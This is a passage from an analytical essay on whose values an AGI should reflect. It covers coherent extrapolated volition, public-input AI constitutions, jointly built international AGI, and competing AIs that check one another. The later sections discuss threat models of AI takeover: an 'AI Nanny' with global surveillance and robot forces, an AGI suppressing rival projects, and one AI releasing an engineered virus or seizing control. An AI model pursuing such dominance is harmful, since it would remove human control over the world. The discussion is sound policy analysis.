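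One of Yudkowsky's aims was to remove the motive to fight over who builds the first superintelligence. If an American and a Chinese laboratory would both run the same procedure on the same eight billion people, neither country would need to win the race to protect its values. He admitted he didn't know whether two such careful projects would still find something to fight over.

They probably would. A government can't easily check from outside whether a rival's AGI follows the agreed procedure, and it would have good reason to suspect a hidden exception. Governments also want security, money and prestige, which depend on who controls the AGI in the meantime. And the bargain only works between people who think they might be wrong, unlike Dennis, Yudkowsky's example of a man who thinks fairness requires that he own the world.

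### Somebody still has to choose

Yudkowsky conceded, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Arbital gives equal weight to everyone now alive. India and China would then have more than a third of the total weight between them, the United States about 4% and Russia less than 2%. An American government that had paid for the AGI might not accept this.

A commenter on the Arbital page lists alternatives to weighting all living people equally. A rich person might want weights that match people's current influence, while others might include future generations or everyone who has ever lived. The commenter adds that equal weights would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, which seems an odd way to avoid a conflict. Arbital argues that the living are an obvious group to choose because they are the ones who can object, whereas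 the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". Followers of Fedorov would be unlikely to accept that argument, because they aim to resurrect the dead.

Deciding how to extrapolate someone's wishes is even harder. Arbital acknowledges that even the phrase "know more" is complicated and value-laden. The AI would have to decide, for example, whether a religious experience counts as knowledge. The order in which people learn things might matter too. A commenter on the 2026 forum post *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* compares values to a taste for beer. Someone who keeps drinking beer may come to like it and be glad, while someone who never starts won't miss it. If love of one's country works like this, the same person could end up a contented patriot or a contented cosmopolitan. Another commenter replies that people who took all the evidence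 into account would reach the same view whatever order they learned it in. This argument is more convincing for factual beliefs than for tastes.

Extrapolation might also show that most people are selfish. Arbital therefore suggests giving the project's contributors a yes-or-no vote, based on their own extrapolated wishes. If they reject the result, the AI tries again without the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else's. If they reject that too, it shuts down. The contributors could only block an outcome, not design one, but if nearly all of them were American, their nationality would matter again at this last step.

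Arbital also advises against using this method for the first AGI, because it is so hard to get right, and recommends giving that AGI only limited tasks. The country that built it would therefore have to stay in control for a while and then give up that control voluntarily.

*Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, another 2026 forum post, argues that the choice of whose wishes an AI extrapolates (their "coherent extrapolated volition", or CEV) matters less than most people think. The post attributes much of what dictators do to the need to stay in power, and argues that a Putin with nothing to fear and unlimited time to think would probably want a world full of flourishing people. It therefore criticises those who would rather race than risk an AI aligned with Xi Jinping's values, because a race makes a future with nothing of human value more likely.

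One commenter disagrees, and considers Putin getting AGI worse than human extinction. He argues that some people enjoy terrorising others and might still enjoy it however much they learned. Nobody has ever reflected in this way, so neither side has direct evidence. The optimistic argument also applies only to an AGI that pursued what Putin would want after reflection. An AGI that carried out his current orders could be far more dangerous.

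### Principles from the public

A less ambitious approach is to ask people what they want now. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the group was roughly representative in age, gender, income and location. Participants used Polis, an online discussion platform, to vote on proposed rules and add their own. By Anthropic's estimate, the resulting constitution shared about half its values with the one it had written for Claude.

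Anthropic then trained a model on the public's version. Ben's Bites' newsletter summary, *What if normal people define the rules for AI*, reports that this model was less biased in some ways than one trained on the company's version, but that the two had similar political opinions. The large change in the written principles made little difference to the model's politics, perhaps because political opinions come mainly from other parts of training, such as the pretraining text. Or the two constitutions may have been too alike on politics, since an American company wrote one and the American public wrote the other.

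*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, but the process did limit the power of a simple majority. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the final rules had to reach a threshold of agreement within the opinion groups it identified. If Americans, Iranians and Chinese all had to agree, however, they might approve only a few vague rules.

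OpenAI has since compared its Model Spec with the views of over 1,000 people, according to its *Collective alignment* (2025). They lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50, but all of them had to read English, which most of the world's people can't do. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in response to some of the disagreements and set others aside because of practical difficulties. The company still decided which changes to accept, and revising its written rules doesn't show that a model's behaviour changed.

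Asking the public can also make a model more national. The developers of Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, wrote a charter of eleven principles that draws on Swiss traditions of direct democracy, privacy and collective decision-making. When they surveyed Swiss residents, only 0.3% of the responses expressed strong disagreement, according to *Apertus* (2025). This shows that the charter suits Switzerland, but a survey in Russia might find similar support for patriotism and strong families.

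*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that citizens keep revising the constitutions of their countries' sovereign models, which might otherwise adopt the norms of the leading AI companies. Each provision would be labelled as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreements stayed visible. In a computer simulation, the process still worked when half the citizens were bad actors, as long as 75% of the deliberating body's members meant well. Real governments might object to the labels. An international AGI could accurately describe the status of Kashmir as contested, but India's government insists that the region is an integral part of India.

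People might choose fairer rules if they didn't know how those rules would affect them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* mentions experiments that used this idea, which the philosopher John Rawls called the "veil of ignorance". An international version could ask people to choose rules for an AGI without knowing which country they would live in. Few would then want it to favour a particular country, such as Russia. But the paper warns that reasonable people can interpret the same rule differently. A rule to respect national sovereignty would favour either Beijing's or Taipei's position on Taiwan, depending on the interpretation.

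A constitution also affects only the systems its developer applies it to. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that Anthropic's constitution played no role in the company's dispute with the Pentagon, because the constitution does not govern military deployments. Even a constitution written by people from every country might not cover the military systems in which loyalty to one nation matters most.

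### One AGI built by many countries

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) distinguishes between making one AI safe and making sure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. An American AGI with excellent values would achieve only the first if another country could build a very different one a month later. The American AGI could try to stop every rival project, but interfering with one in China might be an act of war. The paper warns that other countries might launch a nuclear strike to prevent such an AGI from being built.

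Countries could avoid building one nation's ideology into AGI by developing it together. Turchin and colleagues discuss a proposal by the psychologist Gary Marcus for an AI equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory. They suggest that such a laboratory could build what Ben Goertzel calls an "AI Nanny". This system would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would keep the world under control while people worked out how to build a superintelligence safely.

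Critics reply that making the AI Nanny safe would mean solving almost all the problems of making a superintelligence safe. Turchin and colleagues add that the AI Nanny might need a world government, and they doubt one will form peacefully under current conditions. An AI disaster might persuade countries to give up that much sovereignty, but by then it could be too late.

Forethought has suggested a less demanding model, Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. Members shared ownership and votes, but the American member began with about 61% of both. In an AGI project on similar terms, the United States would have to consult its partners but could outvote them.

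The country that hosts the computers could dominate even if all the partners had equal votes. Its government could send soldiers into the data centre, cut off the electricity or use its own laws, as the US Commerce Department did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The partners could design the system to run only with digital keys from several countries, but the host would no longer need the keys if it stole an unlocked copy.

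Votes in such a project would also go to governments, which often don't speak for their peoples. The Kremlin would hold Russia's vote, and the specialists who left the country after the invasion of Ukraine would have no say. China's delegates would be unlikely to consult Uyghurs. Governments that agree on little else might agree that the AGI should never help people protest, in which case its makers' nationality would matter less only because the AGI served rulers in general.

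### Many AIs with different values

Turchin and colleagues also consider a world with many powerful AIs that keep one another in check. Together they would be more intelligent than any single AI that turned dangerous, and could stop it. Because their goals would differ, one developer's mistake would not affect them all. Some of these AIs might develop from today's countries, which would keep most of their laws, values and territory. An AI from China or the United States would still reflect that country's outlook, but could not impose it on the others.

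This depends on the AIs gaining more from cooperation than from conflict, and having a peaceful way to settle disputes. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could collapse into war or end with one AI in charge. They suggest that ambitious AIs could expand into space in different directions, since there are plenty of stars, but that wouldn't settle a dispute between two AGIs whose governments claimed the same province.

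One AI might also do terrible damage before the others could react, for example by releasing an engineered virus. Turchin and colleagues cite work by Bostrom and others that found the risk is lower when fewer teams compete. Adding projects to preserve a variety of values would therefore make it more likely that at least one was careless.

### Is any standpoint neutral?

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe would reject the search for an AGI with no particular outlook. She argues that politics has no neutral standpoint, and that claims to neutrality hide disagreements. She favours "agonistic pluralism", in which people with rival outlooks compete openly and treat one another as legitimate opponents.

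*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* applies her view to AI. Buyl and colleagues decline to call any model neutral or biased, and they warn that governments could abuse neutrality rules to restrict speech. They would prefer that developers disclose the choices that affect a model's politics and that regulators prevent a few models from dominating. They think the differences they found between models may be healthy. On this view, a Chinese model's Chinese outlook matters less than whether people can choose a model with a different one.

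That is a good argument about chatbots, because someone who dislikes one can switch to another. It is less helpful for an AGI with a decisive strategic advantage, because its rivals could no longer compete. Mouffe's pluralism also requires opponents to accept each other's right to exist and to try again after they lose, which a one-party state does not accept. A world order based on her ideas would therefore not be neutral between China and the liberal democracies.

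Yudkowsky replies that the lack of a perfectly neutral standpoint is no "excuse for not trying" to be fair. An example on Arbital is a builder who reasons that all his choices are equally selfish because they all come from him, so he might as well declare himself God-Emperor of the Universe. This doesn't follow, because extrapolating everyone's wishes would also be his choice but would impose much less on other people.

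When people advise Yudkowsky on what a superintelligence should do, he proposes deleting their names from the advice before reading it. Countries could try the same test. Without the name, "the AGI should put Russia first" gives nobody a reason to choose Russia. "Every AGI should put its own country first" contains no name, but Russia would hardly support it if the Americans were about to build AGI first. A ban on using AGI to conquer other countries does better, because most governments would want whichever country builds AGI first to obey it. The ban disadvantages a government that is planning a conquest, but it is fairer than letting the winner take everything.
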